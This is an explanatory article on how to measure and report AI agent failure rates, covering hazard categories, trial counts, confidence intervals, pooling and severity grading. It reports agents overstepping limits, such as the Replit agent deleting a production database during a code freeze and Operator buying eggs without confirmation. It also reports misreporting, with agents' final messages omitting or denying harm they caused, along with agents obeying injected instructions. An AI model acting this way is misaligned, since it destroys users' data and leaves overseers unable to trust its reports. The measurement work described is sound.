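# Reporting AI Agent Failures: Hazards, Trial Counts, Uncertainty, and What a Test Without Failures Shows

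## Agents, hazards, failures and trials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. A language model alone only produces text, but an agent connected to a mailbox, a database or a payment account can send messages, delete records and move money, so its mistakes can do more harm than a wrong answer. Developers therefore test agents by giving them tasks in a controlled setting and counting the failed attempts. The result is usually a failure rate, such as 1%.

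That figure is hard to interpret because people use "failure" to mean a dangerous circumstance, what the agent did in it, or the damage afterwards, and because they count attempts in different ways.

### Why the same agent acts differently on the same task

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt publicly reported agent accidents as experiments. The agents range from coding agents that run shell commands to wallet agents that sign cryptocurrency transfers, but they all work in a loop. The model receives the user's task, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. It produces an action, ordinary code executes the action, and the result goes back to the model as text. This repeats until the model signals that the task is done or runs out of turns.

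Engineers call the code around the model a harness or scaffold. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. So we can't say how often a given model deletes things without specifying the harness.

Even with both held fixed, two attempts at the same task can differ. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely piece, which should remove the variation.

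Setting the temperature to zero does not make an agent's results repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers 120 complete passes through a set of tasks, ten for each of six configurations under each of two harnesses, or 60,000 attempts. The share of tasks solved changed from pass to pass even at temperature zero. For one pairing of model and harness, the spread between passes was larger at zero than at 0.6 (1.2% against 0.7%). Rounding probably causes some of the variation at temperature zero. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, and the order in which a server adds them can change the last digit, which is enough to flip a close choice between two words.

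Such a flip might change a phrase in a chatbot's reply, but in an agent it can change which file the program opens first, and everything the model reads after that. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fulfils orders, sometimes charging the card before it checks the stock and sometimes after. Either sequence can complete the order, but if the agent charges the card first and is interrupted before it checks the stock, the customer has paid for goods that may not be available.

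### Hazard, failure and harm: the Replit deletion

In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a service that turns plain-language requests into working software, deleted the live ("production") database of an app that Jason Lemkin was making. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for people who build software businesses, had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without his permission. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the incident to 18 July. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, and said the agent had been given eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post quoted by Fortune (2025): "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

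How it happened is less certain. In a message that appears in heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent said it had run `npm run db:push` because it panicked when the database looked empty. That message is generated text rather than a log, and it is not evidence that the agent panicked. The agent was also wrong when it said the data could not be recovered, because Lemkin then recovered it.

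A *hazard* is a feature of the situation that can lead the agent to cause harm, and it can be present without causing any. In this case, Replit at the time used a single database for preview, testing and live data, so routine development work could reach live records. This hazard existed before anything went wrong, and Lemkin had been working with it for about a week.

A *failure* is a run in which the agent does something the tester has defined in advance as unacceptable. For Replit, the natural definition would be any change to production data without permission, and the agent failed by that definition. Defining failure in advance matters because the choice of definition can change the result. A tester who had defined failure as permanent loss of data would have counted none, because a backup existed.

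*Harm* is the damage that a failure causes, graded by severity. In this case, it was the temporary loss of real data from an app that Lemkin described in heise online as a demo, plus around 100 hours of his working time. Without the backup, the same failure would have done far more harm. A failure can also do almost no harm. According to the article from The Register in the AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025), Lemkin wrote on 20 July that the agent had broken the code freeze again within seconds, and the article mentions no second lost database. This is why Rabanser and colleagues want the probability of a failure kept apart from its consequences, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power. A component that fails rarely but catastrophically may be less acceptable than one that fails often but harmlessly.

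The distinction also affects what developers fix. Replit responded mainly to the hazard, by separating the development database from the production one. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. Such changes protect the records even if the model is no better at obeying a freeze.

A hazard can exist without an attacker. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues catalogued, 62 had none. In one of them, the hazard was a long inbox. The assistant compressed its conversation history to save space, lost the user's instruction to only suggest deletions, and then deleted more than 200 emails.

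### Scenario, run, trial and scorer

To measure how often an agent fails, a tester needs a repeatable version of a situation like Lemkin's. A *scenario* is one fixed test situation, with a set task, tools, data and instructions. Wang and colleagues built one from the Replit report. In it, the user complains that search is broken in a demo application, and the standing instructions declare a code freeze. According to the project's documentation, preview, test and production share a database. The test suite recreates the table of executives each time it starts, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 production records. Wang and colleagues also built a *matched control*, a copy of the scenario that differs only in removing the hazard by having the tests use a temporary database. The records survived in all 15 control runs.

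The scenario differs from the reported event in one respect. Its dangerous action is running the tests, whereas the agent's message to Lemkin named a different command. A scenario tests the situation its builder wrote down, which may not be the one that occurred. Even small edits produce a new scenario. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an agent that handles "I want to cancel my subscription" but has trouble with "please end my plan".

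A *run* is one attempt by the agent at one scenario, from start to end. Terms vary between sources, which causes confusion. Anthropic calls each attempt a *trial*, Wang and colleagues call it a *session*, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* uses *run* for a full pass through all the tasks. It is safer to reserve *trial* for the unit counted in the denominator of a failure rate, and to state each time what that unit is. The unit may be a run or a scenario, and the count may exclude some attempts. Wang and colleagues, for instance, excluded 39 attempts from their denominators because they had ended in an error such as a timeout.

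The *scorer* decides whether a run was a failure, and it can be code, another model or a person. Anthropic describes the trade-offs. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can misjudge a valid result that takes an unexpected form. A model handles open-ended results better, but its verdicts on the same result vary and need checking against human judgement, which is slow and expensive.

The evidence a scorer examines matters as much as the type of scorer. An agent may report in its last message that it booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Wang and colleagues used code to inspect the final state of files, accounts and sent mail, and ignored what the agent reported. In 77 of 136 harmful runs with the model Gemini 3.5 Flash, the final message omitted or denied the harm, so a scorer that relied on those messages would have missed more than half of these failures.

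### What a failure rate belongs to

A failure rate is the probability that a trial ends in failure under stated conditions. Testers estimate it by dividing the number of failures by the number of trials. The conditions include the agent with its model and harness, the tools, the scenarios, the instructions and the scorer. Changing any of them can change the failure rate, sometimes drastically.

How often an agent causes harm varies with its model. Across the 108 replications that Wang and colleagues built, five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard present. In the Replit scenario, Wang and colleagues report that current models wiped the records in about half of the runs. GPT-5.6-luna wiped them in none of 60 repeated runs, so the average is a poor guide to that model.

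Tools can matter more. In one of their scenarios, a tool's description changes after the user has approved the tool. Harm followed in 15 of 16 runs when approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a fingerprint of the description that the system checked at every call.

The text an agent reads during a run has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues picked scenarios in which each model had already failed repeatedly, and added a note after every tool output. When the note stated the hazard and its consequence (in the Replit scenario, that the tests drop the production database), Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs. When the note stated the fact without the consequence, the model caused harm in 58% of runs.

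The choice of scenarios affected harm rates much more than the choice of model. Differences between replications accounted for 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between models for 2%. Two testers who use different scenarios could easily publish rates for the same agent that look like rates for two different agents, even if neither made a mistake.

A test's definition of success can also count a good outcome as a failure. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The scorer recorded a failure, although the user would have got a better result than the test's designers had planned for.

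### An invented example: the office agent

This example uses a hypothetical office agent and invented numbers to illustrate the arithmetic. The agent reads mail and documents, edits files, sends messages and pays invoices. Its developer tests it in 2,000 runs, with a separate definition of failure for each of four hazards, and finds 20 failures, a rate of 1.0%.

| Hazard (invented data) | Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Runs | Failures | Failures / runs |
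|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Wrong target | 40 | 5 | 200 | 16 | 8.0% |
| Action without confirmation | 148 | 5 | 740 | 2 | 0.27% |
| Payment to a wrong recipient | 4 | 15 | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 392 | | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% |

Injected instructions are commands that an outsider hides in material the agent reads, such as "forward the customer list" in an email. The agent fails if it obeys them. In the wrong-target scenarios, two files, folders or accounts are easy to confuse, and the agent fails if it alters the wrong one. Action without confirmation means taking a step that needed the user's approval first. Rabanser and colleagues describe a real case in which a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought some for $31.43 without asking. The payment scenarios include a plausible but wrong recipient for an invoice.

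Each run in this table is one trial. If the developer counted scenarios instead, and called a scenario failed when any of its runs failed, the 16 wrong-target failures could mean anywhere from 4 to 16 failed scenarios out of 40, depending on how many occurred in the same scenario. The payment row also needs a count of *exposed runs*, in which the agent reached the point where the hazard could cause a failure. Only 45 of its 60 runs were exposed, because in the other 15 the agent stopped or went astray before the payment step and had no opportunity to pay anyone.

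Each of these percentages is only an estimate of the true failure rate. If the developer ran another 2,000 runs under identical conditions, chance alone could easily produce 15 failures or 26. A *95% confidence interval* expresses this variation as a range around the estimate. The method used to calculate it captures the true rate in at least about 95% of repeated experiments, though any particular interval either contains the true rate or misses it. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 63 of their replications, it caused harm in 12% of the runs with the hazard present, with a 95% interval from 9% to 18%. That result is consistent with a true rate of 16%, but a true rate of 30% would be unlikely to produce it. The interval accounts only for chance, so if a scorer overlooks half the failures, the interval will be wrong even if it is narrow.

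Often the only concern is that the true failure rate is higher than the estimate. The *95% upper limit* is the one-sided version of the interval. It is the highest failure rate consistent with the data at the 5% level. If the true rate were above this limit, a test would produce as few failures as were observed, or fewer, less than 5% of the time. The limit can be calculated even when there are no failures, and for the payment row it is well above 0%.

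## Reporting failures hazard by hazard

The developer of the office agent sorted its scenarios by hazard before running any of them. Each row of the table is a *hazard category*, a set of scenarios that share one kind of hazard and one definition of failure. A usable category definition states which feature puts a scenario in the category and what the agent has to do for a run to count as a failure. In the wrong-target category, each scenario contains two easily confused items, and a run counts as a failure if the agent changes the wrong one.

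Since the hazard is part of the situation, a tester can assign every scenario to a category in advance, including those in which the agent never fails. A failure rate requires this because its denominator includes successful runs. If the developer had only sorted the 20 failures afterwards, by what seemed to have gone wrong, the result would be counts such as "16 mix-ups and 2 obeyed injections", with no number of runs to divide them by.

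### The Replit scenario under five labels

People also classify failures by properties other than the hazard, and many lists mix several of these properties. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 sets of safety tests into ten risk categories. One category, indirect prompt injection, is a hazard, while another, privacy, is a kind of harm. If an office agent obeys a hidden instruction to forward the customer list, the failure belongs under both.

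The Replit scenario, in which the agent can run tests against a shared live database during a code freeze, is harder to file. For a run that wipes the records, the labels are:

| Label | What it records | Value in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard category | The feature of the situation that can lead to harm | The test suite uses the live database |
| Root cause | Why the agent's action did harm | Wrong target, or disregard of the code freeze |
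| Attacker | Who, if anyone, set out to cause the harm | Nobody |
| Kind of harm | What the failure damages | Data loss |
| Severity | How bad the damage is | Moderate with a backup, very high without |

The root cause is the most debatable of these. Wang and colleagues' guide to labelling incidents has three labels that fit. "Wrong target" is for an agent that acts on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount. "Instruction disregard" is for one that breaks an explicit constraint, such as a code freeze. "Unchecked authority" is for a high-impact step taken without the confirmation that a human process would require. The guide allows unchecked authority only when nothing else applies, and otherwise prefers the cause closest to the agent's decision, which still leaves two candidates. An agent that changes a system it has identified as frozen disregards an instruction. One that runs the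 tests to check its repair, without looking up which database they use, hits a wrong target. Two runs of the same scenario could therefore get different root-cause labels, but their hazard category is the same because the tests use the live database whatever the agent does.

The same harm can occur with or without an attacker. An agent may email the wrong person because it misread an address or because a hidden instruction supplied the wrong one. Li and colleagues classify such cases by root cause rather than surface behaviour. This is useful to developers because clearer contact names would prevent the misreading but wouldn't stop the agent from following the hidden instruction.

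The kind of harm is usually the easiest label to agree on but the least useful for fixing the agent. Data loss was the most common harm among the 72 real-world incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, with 32 cases, but almost any hazard can cause it. A company reading a table organised by harm would learn to keep backups, but not what to change in the agent.

A catalogue can give one event several labels of the same type. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 publicly disclosed events in *The Agent Incident Registry* and matched them to an industry list of ten risks for agents. The 451 events within the list's scope received 964 codes, about two each. Multiple codes work well for searching, but in a table of failure rates the rows would no longer add up to the total. It's simplest to give each scenario one primary category and to note any rows that overlap.

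### How pooling hides a high rate

A pooled failure rate is an average of the rates for each hazard, weighted by each hazard's share of the runs. For the office agent:

50% × 0.2% + 10% × 8.0% + 37% × 0.27% + 3% × 0% = 1.0%

The wrong-target scenarios make up a tenth of the runs but account for 16 of the 20 failures. The other three hazards together produced 4 failures in 1,800 runs, or 0.2%. So the pooled rate of 1.0% isn't close to the rate for any hazard in the table. A customer who uses the agent to tidy folders with similar names would face a failure rate of 8%, eight times the pooled rate.

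The weights come from the developer's choice of scenarios, and that choice can change the pooled rate without any change to the agent. Here are three ways to divide 2,000 runs, assuming that the rate for each hazard stays as it was:

| Mix of runs (invented data) | Injected instructions | Wrong target | No confirmation | Payment | Expected failures | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 200 | 740 | 60 | 20 | 1.0% |
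| Few wrong-target runs | 1,180 | 20 | 740 | 60 | 6 | 0.3% |
| Many wrong-target runs | 200 | 1,000 | 740 | 60 | 82 | 4.1% |

A change in the mix of runs can make a worse agent look better. Suppose the developer tests a new version and counts 3 failures in 1,000 injection runs (0.3%), 4 in 40 wrong-target runs (10%), 3 in 900 confirmation runs (0.33%) and none in 60 payment runs (0%). Three of the rates have risen and none has fallen, but the pooled rate has halved to 0.5%. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Applying the same weights to both versions corrects it. With the original mix, the new version's rate is 1.3%, against 1.0% for the old one.

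Pooling would be reasonable if the mix of hazards in the test matched the mix in ordinary use, because the pooled rate would then predict the share of tasks that fail. But developers rarely know the mix in ordinary use, and they deliberately fill tests with hazards that are rare there. Customers also differ, and with separate rates each can weight the hazards to suit their own work.

The same problem arises with real data. In the registry of Kumar and colleagues, 81 of 336 events in which a generative AI agent acted (24%) involved real harm. The share was 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems, but most of that gap could come from the mix of events in each group. The registry includes accidents and attacks in the field, which nearly always involve harm, as well as researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability reports, which almost never do, and the autonomous group has more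 of the field events. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full registry the same mix, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. They warn that some of the underlying cells hold only one or two events, so the adjusted figures don't show that autonomy is harmless.

### ROGUE-AI: 108 incidents with matched controls

The most detailed evidence on how agents' harm rates differ between hazards comes from ROGUE-AI, the framework Wang and colleagues used to rebuild reported incidents. They began with 253 reports. AI agents checked each report against the most detailed source they could open and confirmed 244, 76 of them after a correction. Of the 244, 199 were suitable for rebuilding because an action chosen by the agent in the incident had caused the harm and the rebuild would not require training a model.

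Wang and colleagues then grouped the incidents by setting (such as coding or payments) and root cause, which gave 38 classes. They used a fixed rule to pick the one or two incidents with the strongest evidence from each class. These incidents and others from the same classes yielded 108 replications of 96 incidents.

AI agents also built the replications, and a model from a different vendor reviewed each one. Five models then attempted every replication three times with the hazard present and three times in each control. The main experiment had 6,439 completed runs, including runs with defences in place. As in the Replit scenario, code determined whether harm had occurred.

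The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of matched control runs without it. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard and in 1 of 549 without it.

The control makes it possible to say what the 18% is a rate of. A harm rate on its own has several explanations. The task might lead to damage even in a safe environment, the scorer might count harmless changes as harm, or the agent might be careless in general. All of these would also produce harm in the control, which keeps the task, the tools and whatever makes the dangerous action attractive. The effect of the hazard is therefore the difference between the two rates:

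effect of the hazard = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate in the control

For GPT-5.6-luna, this is 17.9% − 0.2%, or 17.7 percentage points. The office agent's developer could do the same by copying each wrong-target scenario and giving the two files clearly different names. If the agent still altered the wrong file in 7% of runs, similar names would explain only about 1 of the 8 percentage points, and renaming files would help little.

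Wang and colleagues tried to keep everything except the hazard the same between each test and its control. In the injection replications, they replaced the attacker's text with neutral text of equal length in the same place. Code compared the files, tools and prompts of the two versions. They also required a reckless script to cause the harm when the hazard was present but never in a control, and a careful script to cause no harm in either. In seven replications, no control passed the comparison, for example because the control lacked the path by which the harm happens. Some of the difference measured in those seven may therefore come from the faulty control.

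### What the rates by root cause add

In ROGUE-AI, the root cause can serve as a hazard category. Each reported incident had its root-cause label before any of the five models attempted the replication, so the denominator includes successful runs too. The ranges below run from the lowest of the five models to the highest.

| Root cause of the incident | Replications | Harm with the hazard | Harm in the controls |
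|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction (obeying text from a web page, email or similar) | 43 | 0–28% | 0–1% |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29–44% | 0–3% |
| Untrusted component (a malicious or altered tool or package) | 13 | 49–73% | 0% |
| Wrong target | 10 | 17–21% | 0% |
| Goal overreach (leaving the task's scope to reach the goal) | 9 | 21–45% | 0% |
| Instruction disregard | 8 | 0–30% | 0% |
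| Fabrication (false statements that someone relied on) | 4 | 0–20% | 0% |
| Failure escalation (a recovery attempt that causes the harm) | 2 | 0–17% | 0% |
| Manipulation (persuasion in conversation) | 2 | 0% | 0–11% |
| All | 108 | 18–33% | 0–1% |

The rows add up to 110 because a replication of incidents with two root causes counts in both.

GPT-5.6-luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have almost the same pooled rate, 18% and 19%, but they fail on different hazards. GPT-5.6-luna obeyed untrusted instructions in 7% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in its 138 runs with such instructions. In the instruction-disregard replications, GPT-5.6-luna never caused harm, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 23% of runs. The pooled rates would not help a company choose between them for an inbox full of strangers' emails.

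Grouping by attacker would hide just as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 0% of runs with untrusted instructions and 62% of runs with untrusted components. The combined rate across all 60 runs with an attacker is 13%, which suggests moderate resistance to attacks and hides that difference. A defence that searches incoming text for hidden commands would not have helped with the components, because the user had asked the agent to install them.

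The pooled range also depends on the mix of incidents. Without the 13 untrusted-component replications, it falls from 18–33% to 14–28%. There is a case for leaving out two of them, in which a malicious mail server copies every message, so any email the agent sends counts as harm. Wang and colleagues say these two measure the component more than the model.

Even a single row of this table combines results from different scenarios. Root causes explained only 18% of the variance in harm rates, far less than the individual replications did. All five models caused harm in 18 of the replications, none did in 51, and they split on the other 39. A 20% failure rate for a hazard may therefore mean that the agent fails one time in five in every scenario, or that it always fails in a fifth of the scenarios and never in the rest. Each row should include the number of scenarios as well as the number of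 runs, and preferably the number of scenarios with at least one failure.

Some rates in the table come from very few runs. With three runs per condition, a row of two replications has about six runs per model, so the 17% for failure escalation represents one harmful run. The 11% in the manipulation controls represents GPT-5.6-luna's only harmful run out of 549 control runs. Fifteen of the replications later ran 30 more times with that model, but the table doesn't include those runs. The differences between untrusted instructions and untrusted components are far too large to be likely by chance, but the order of the last three rows is not meaningful.

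The labels are another source of error, because language models assigned them. Two models labelled each incident and disagreed on at least one label for 134 of them. A third model settled the disagreements. One of the researchers checked 30 incidents and agreed with every root-cause label. But when a model relabelled the 72 real-world incidents without seeing the original labels, it chose the same root cause for only 55. If a quarter of the labels are open to dispute, rows with fewer than ten replications could change considerably.

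The incidents are also a selected sample, since somebody had to notice each one, publish it and supply enough evidence. All the replications ran in simulated environments with the same simple agent loop. The 18–33% rate applies to these replications and doesn't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, which must be far lower.

### One total score or separate rows

Total scores have advantages. Someone choosing one agent needs a ranking, and separate rows don't provide one when each agent is better on some hazards. A total uses all 2,000 runs, so chance affects it less than it affects a row based on 60 runs. It is also harder to cherry-pick, since a vendor with ten rows can advertise the best one. Rabanser and colleagues combine most of their reliability measures into an overall score to compare agents.

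*SkillTester* (2026), a benchmark for add-on packages called skills, averages the pass rates from three groups of security checks (abnormal behaviour, permission limits and protection of sensitive data) and converts the average into a label. A score of 100 means "Pass", 80 or more means "Caution", and anything lower means "Risky". A skill that passes every check in two groups but only 40% of the checks on sensitive data averages 80, so it gets "Caution", the same label as a skill that fails one check.

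An average unsafe rate across hazards is a weak basis for ranking models, because the order depends on the weights. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful requests, AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure obedience to injected instructions, and ODCV-Bench measures whether an agent under pressure to meet a target breaks ethical or legal constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 had unsafe rates of 6% on AgentHarm, 100% on AgentDojo, 0% on InjecAgent and 12% on ODCV-Bench. Grok 4.20 had rates of 74%, 40%, 2% and 67% on the same benchmarks, in the same order. With equal weights, the averages are 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 46% for Grok 4.20. If AgentDojo gets half the weight and the other three share the rest equally, the averages become 53% and 44%, which reverses the order.

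Across the whole group, Li and colleagues found no evidence that the benchmarks rank models alike. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common, and got 0.10. This probably overstates the disagreement, because ten of the eleven models in the calculation scored 0% on InjecAgent, so that benchmark barely ranks them. But the reversal between Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 doesn't depend on Kendall's W, and the gaps behind it are far larger than chance would produce. The design of the scenarios affects the rankings as well as the hazard being tested, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on one test of injection and 0% on another.

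Pooling results within a hazard is safer than pooling across hazards. AgentDojo tests injections in banking, Slack, travel and general office work, and the model rankings in these four settings agreed closely. A tester who merged them would lose little information about which model resists injection best.

The larger number of runs makes the total more precise, but only as an estimate of the average over that particular mix. The developer learns nothing more about wrong targets, for which there are still 200 runs.

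A total is useful when the scenarios and weights are fixed and the models are compared on the same cases. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, an overactive safety filter and a setup error left only 63 usable replications. They compared its 12% rate with the five earlier models' rates on the same 63 (15% to 35%) rather than on all 108. A report should show the weights and the separate rows beside the total so that readers with different priorities can recalculate it.

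### When a row has too few trials

The strongest practical objection to separate rows is that each row has fewer runs. The office agent's 2,000 runs are plenty for estimating one overall rate, but its payment row has only 60. If the developer also split each hazard by tool and by type of customer, many rows would have fewer than ten runs, and most of the differences between them would be noise.

Fixing the categories in advance removes part of the problem. If an agent's true failure rate is 1% for each of 20 hazards and a tester runs each hazard 100 times, there is about a 31% chance that at least one hazard will have an observed rate of 4% or more. A tester who invents categories after seeing the results can find such a rate in almost any data. Categories chosen this way can also hide a bad result. If the developer merged wrong targets with missing confirmations after seeing the counts,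 the 8% would become 18 failures in 940 runs, or 1.9%. Sensible categories separate only hazards that need different repairs or different definitions of failure. Wang and colleagues used 38 classes to choose incidents but published harm rates for nine root causes, because 14 of the classes contained only one incident each.

The developer can also report merged rows beside the separate ones. Paying the wrong recipient and editing the wrong file both involve confusing two similar things, so the developer could add a row that combines them, with 16 failures in 260 runs, or 6.2%. The separate rows show that all 16 failures involved files, folders or accounts rather than payments. The merged row reminds readers that 60 payment runs without a failure are weak evidence that payments have a different failure rate.

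A more ambitious approach is to estimate the hazards' failure rates together with a *hierarchical model*, which assumes that each hazard has its own true rate, drawn from a common distribution. The model estimates that distribution from all the rows, then pulls each row's estimate towards the overall average. This is called *partial pooling*, because it lies between using one rate for all hazards and estimating each rate separately. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains that, in tests of language models, the fewer observations an item has, the more its estimate depends on data from the other items.

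A simplified version needs only arithmetic. Suppose the common distribution carries as much information as 50 extra runs with one failure, an average of 2%. Each estimate is then (failures + 1) / (runs + 50):

| Hazard (invented data) | Separate estimate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 2 / 1,000 = 0.20% | 3 / 1,050 = 0.29% |
| Wrong target | 16 / 200 = 8.0% | 17 / 250 = 6.8% |
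| Action without confirmation | 2 / 740 = 0.27% | 3 / 790 = 0.38% |
| Payment to a wrong recipient | 0 / 60 = 0% | 1 / 110 = 0.91% |

The payment estimate rises from an implausible zero to about 1%, and the injection estimate hardly changes. In a real analysis, the software would use the data to estimate both the average and how strongly to pull each row's estimate toward it. The pull is weaker when the rows differ widely, as they do here.

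Government testers favour statistical models of this kind. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, developed one called HiBayES because evaluation data come in layers, with repeated attempts at each item and multiple items in each subject area. It says conventional analyses often overlook these layers and so overestimate or underestimate what an AI model can do. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, recommends related models, partly because they show how much of the variation comes from each source.

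Partial pooling towards a single average assumes that the hazards are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing any results, the tester has no reason to expect a higher rate for one than for another. Here the tester has a reason to expect a higher rate for payments, because those scenarios resemble the wrong-target ones. The true payment rate might be near 8%, and an estimate of 0.91% would then be dangerously reassuring. The developer could instead pull the payment estimate towards the wrong-target row, which would give a much higher figure. Because the payment runs had no failures, the choice rests largely on judgement. Partial pooling also makes the estimate for the worst hazard less cautious by lowering it, here from 8.0% to 6.8%.

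Researchers can check whether borrowing improves predictions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial in which people attempted five laboratory tasks, fitted models that kept the tasks separate and models that partially pooled them. The researchers chose a partially pooled model using leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts each observation from all the others. Cross-validation is less helpful for a row without failures, because every omitted payment run would be a success and a model that predicts a 0.9% failure rate would do almost as well as one that predicts 0.1%. Reports should therefore always show the separate counts next to the modelled estimates.

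### Why severity needs its own columns

Reporting each hazard in a separate row still counts all failures within that hazard equally. Li and colleagues point out that a benchmark that counts failures this way gives an unnecessary notification the same weight as a transfer of $10,000 to the wrong account. They found that only 2 of the 40 benchmarks weight failures by severity.

A tester has to grade severity separately from the hazard category. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in physical settings, gives each cause of a hazard both a category and a severity score from 1 to 10. Two language models supplied the scores, and their rankings agreed almost perfectly. People who compared 30 pairs of hazards from different severity levels agreed with the resulting order in 93% of cases. That is good evidence that the order is sensible, but weak evidence about the distances between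 scores. An average severity score only makes sense if the steps between scores are comparable, and nobody has shown that the step from 8 to 9 is as large as the step from 2 to 3.

Multiplying frequency by severity, the classic formula for risk, has a similar weakness. Rabanser and colleagues give violations a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and calculate a safety score as 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of its tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and so does an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of its tasks (1 − 0.01 × 1). Few companies would consider these agents equally safe if high severity means sending the customer database to a stranger.

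The average severity of violations is also misleading on its own, because additional minor violations lower it. An agent that commits one high-severity violation has an average of 1. If it also commits nine low-severity violations, the average falls to 0.33, even though the agent has behaved worse. Rabanser and colleagues publish the violation rate alongside the average severity and break violations down by severity level. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine on average.

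Counts by grade avoid these problems and need no weights. For the office agent, a minor failure might be one the user can undo within an hour, a serious one might take days of work to fix or cost money, and a critical one might be impossible to undo. Since test runs cause no real damage, the developer has to grade what would have happened in use and state assumptions, such as whether a backup exists.

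| Hazard (invented data) | Runs | Minor | Serious | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong target | 200 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Action without confirmation | 740 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment to a wrong recipient | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overall failure rate is 40 times as high for wrong targets as for injected instructions (8.0% against 0.2%). The critical failure rates are 0.5% and 0.2%, but they rest on one failure and two failures respectively, so the data can't establish which is higher. A developer who looked only at the overall rates would spend the whole repair budget on confusing file names and leave the leak of the customer list for later.

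## Which situations the tests reached

The office agent's payment row has 60 runs and no failures. But those runs cover only four scenarios, and in a quarter of the runs the agent never reached the payment step. *Coverage* means the hazards, and the conditions under each hazard, that the tests reached. To describe it, a tester has to state which hazards were listed and, for each one, which conditions varied and how many runs reached it.

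A large number of runs doesn't guarantee any of this. Suppose the developer ran a single payment scenario 10,000 times without a failure. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.03%, but it would apply only to that scenario, because every run would involve the same invoice, supplier and wrong recipient. The developer still wouldn't know what the agent does with a scanned invoice.

The agent's handling of payments might depend on how similar the recipients' names are, the invoice's format, its currency, the amount, and the length of the conversation so far. With three settings for each, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and four scenarios cover at most four of them. Software testers often try only enough combinations to include every pair of settings at least once, which here takes about a dozen scenarios. These would include a scanned invoice in a long conversation, but they could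 miss a failure that occurs only when the invoice is also in a foreign currency. A report is therefore more useful to readers if it lists the conditions that stayed fixed as well as those that varied.

### Where a hazard list comes from

Testers can build a hazard list from incident records, structured hazard analysis and expert review, and each of these has different gaps.

The hazards in incident records are known to occur. For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 events. But the registry, like ROGUE-AI, can only include what somebody noticed and published. One security research site was the first source for 75 of the 336 events in which a generative AI agent acted, so the interests of whoever runs that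 site visibly affect what the registry contains.

*Structured hazard analysis*, which engineers developed for systems such as chemical plants and aircraft, starts from what the system can do. For each action the agent can take, the analyst asks what would happen if the agent took it at the wrong time, on the wrong object, twice, or not at all. If the action is paying an invoice, the hazards include paying early, paying the wrong recipient, paying twice and not paying. The method can find hazards that have never caused an incident, but only among the actions and connections the analyst knows about. For example, an analyst who believes that a test machine has no internet connection won't ask what the agent might do to real companies.

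In an expert review, people who know similar systems look for omissions. Published lists of risks, such as the OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications, are a substitute that takes less work, but they change as researchers learn more. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes voluntary guidance that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026. The guidance has a separate category for serious actions that break the limits on an agent's task when neither an operator nor an attacker directed them.

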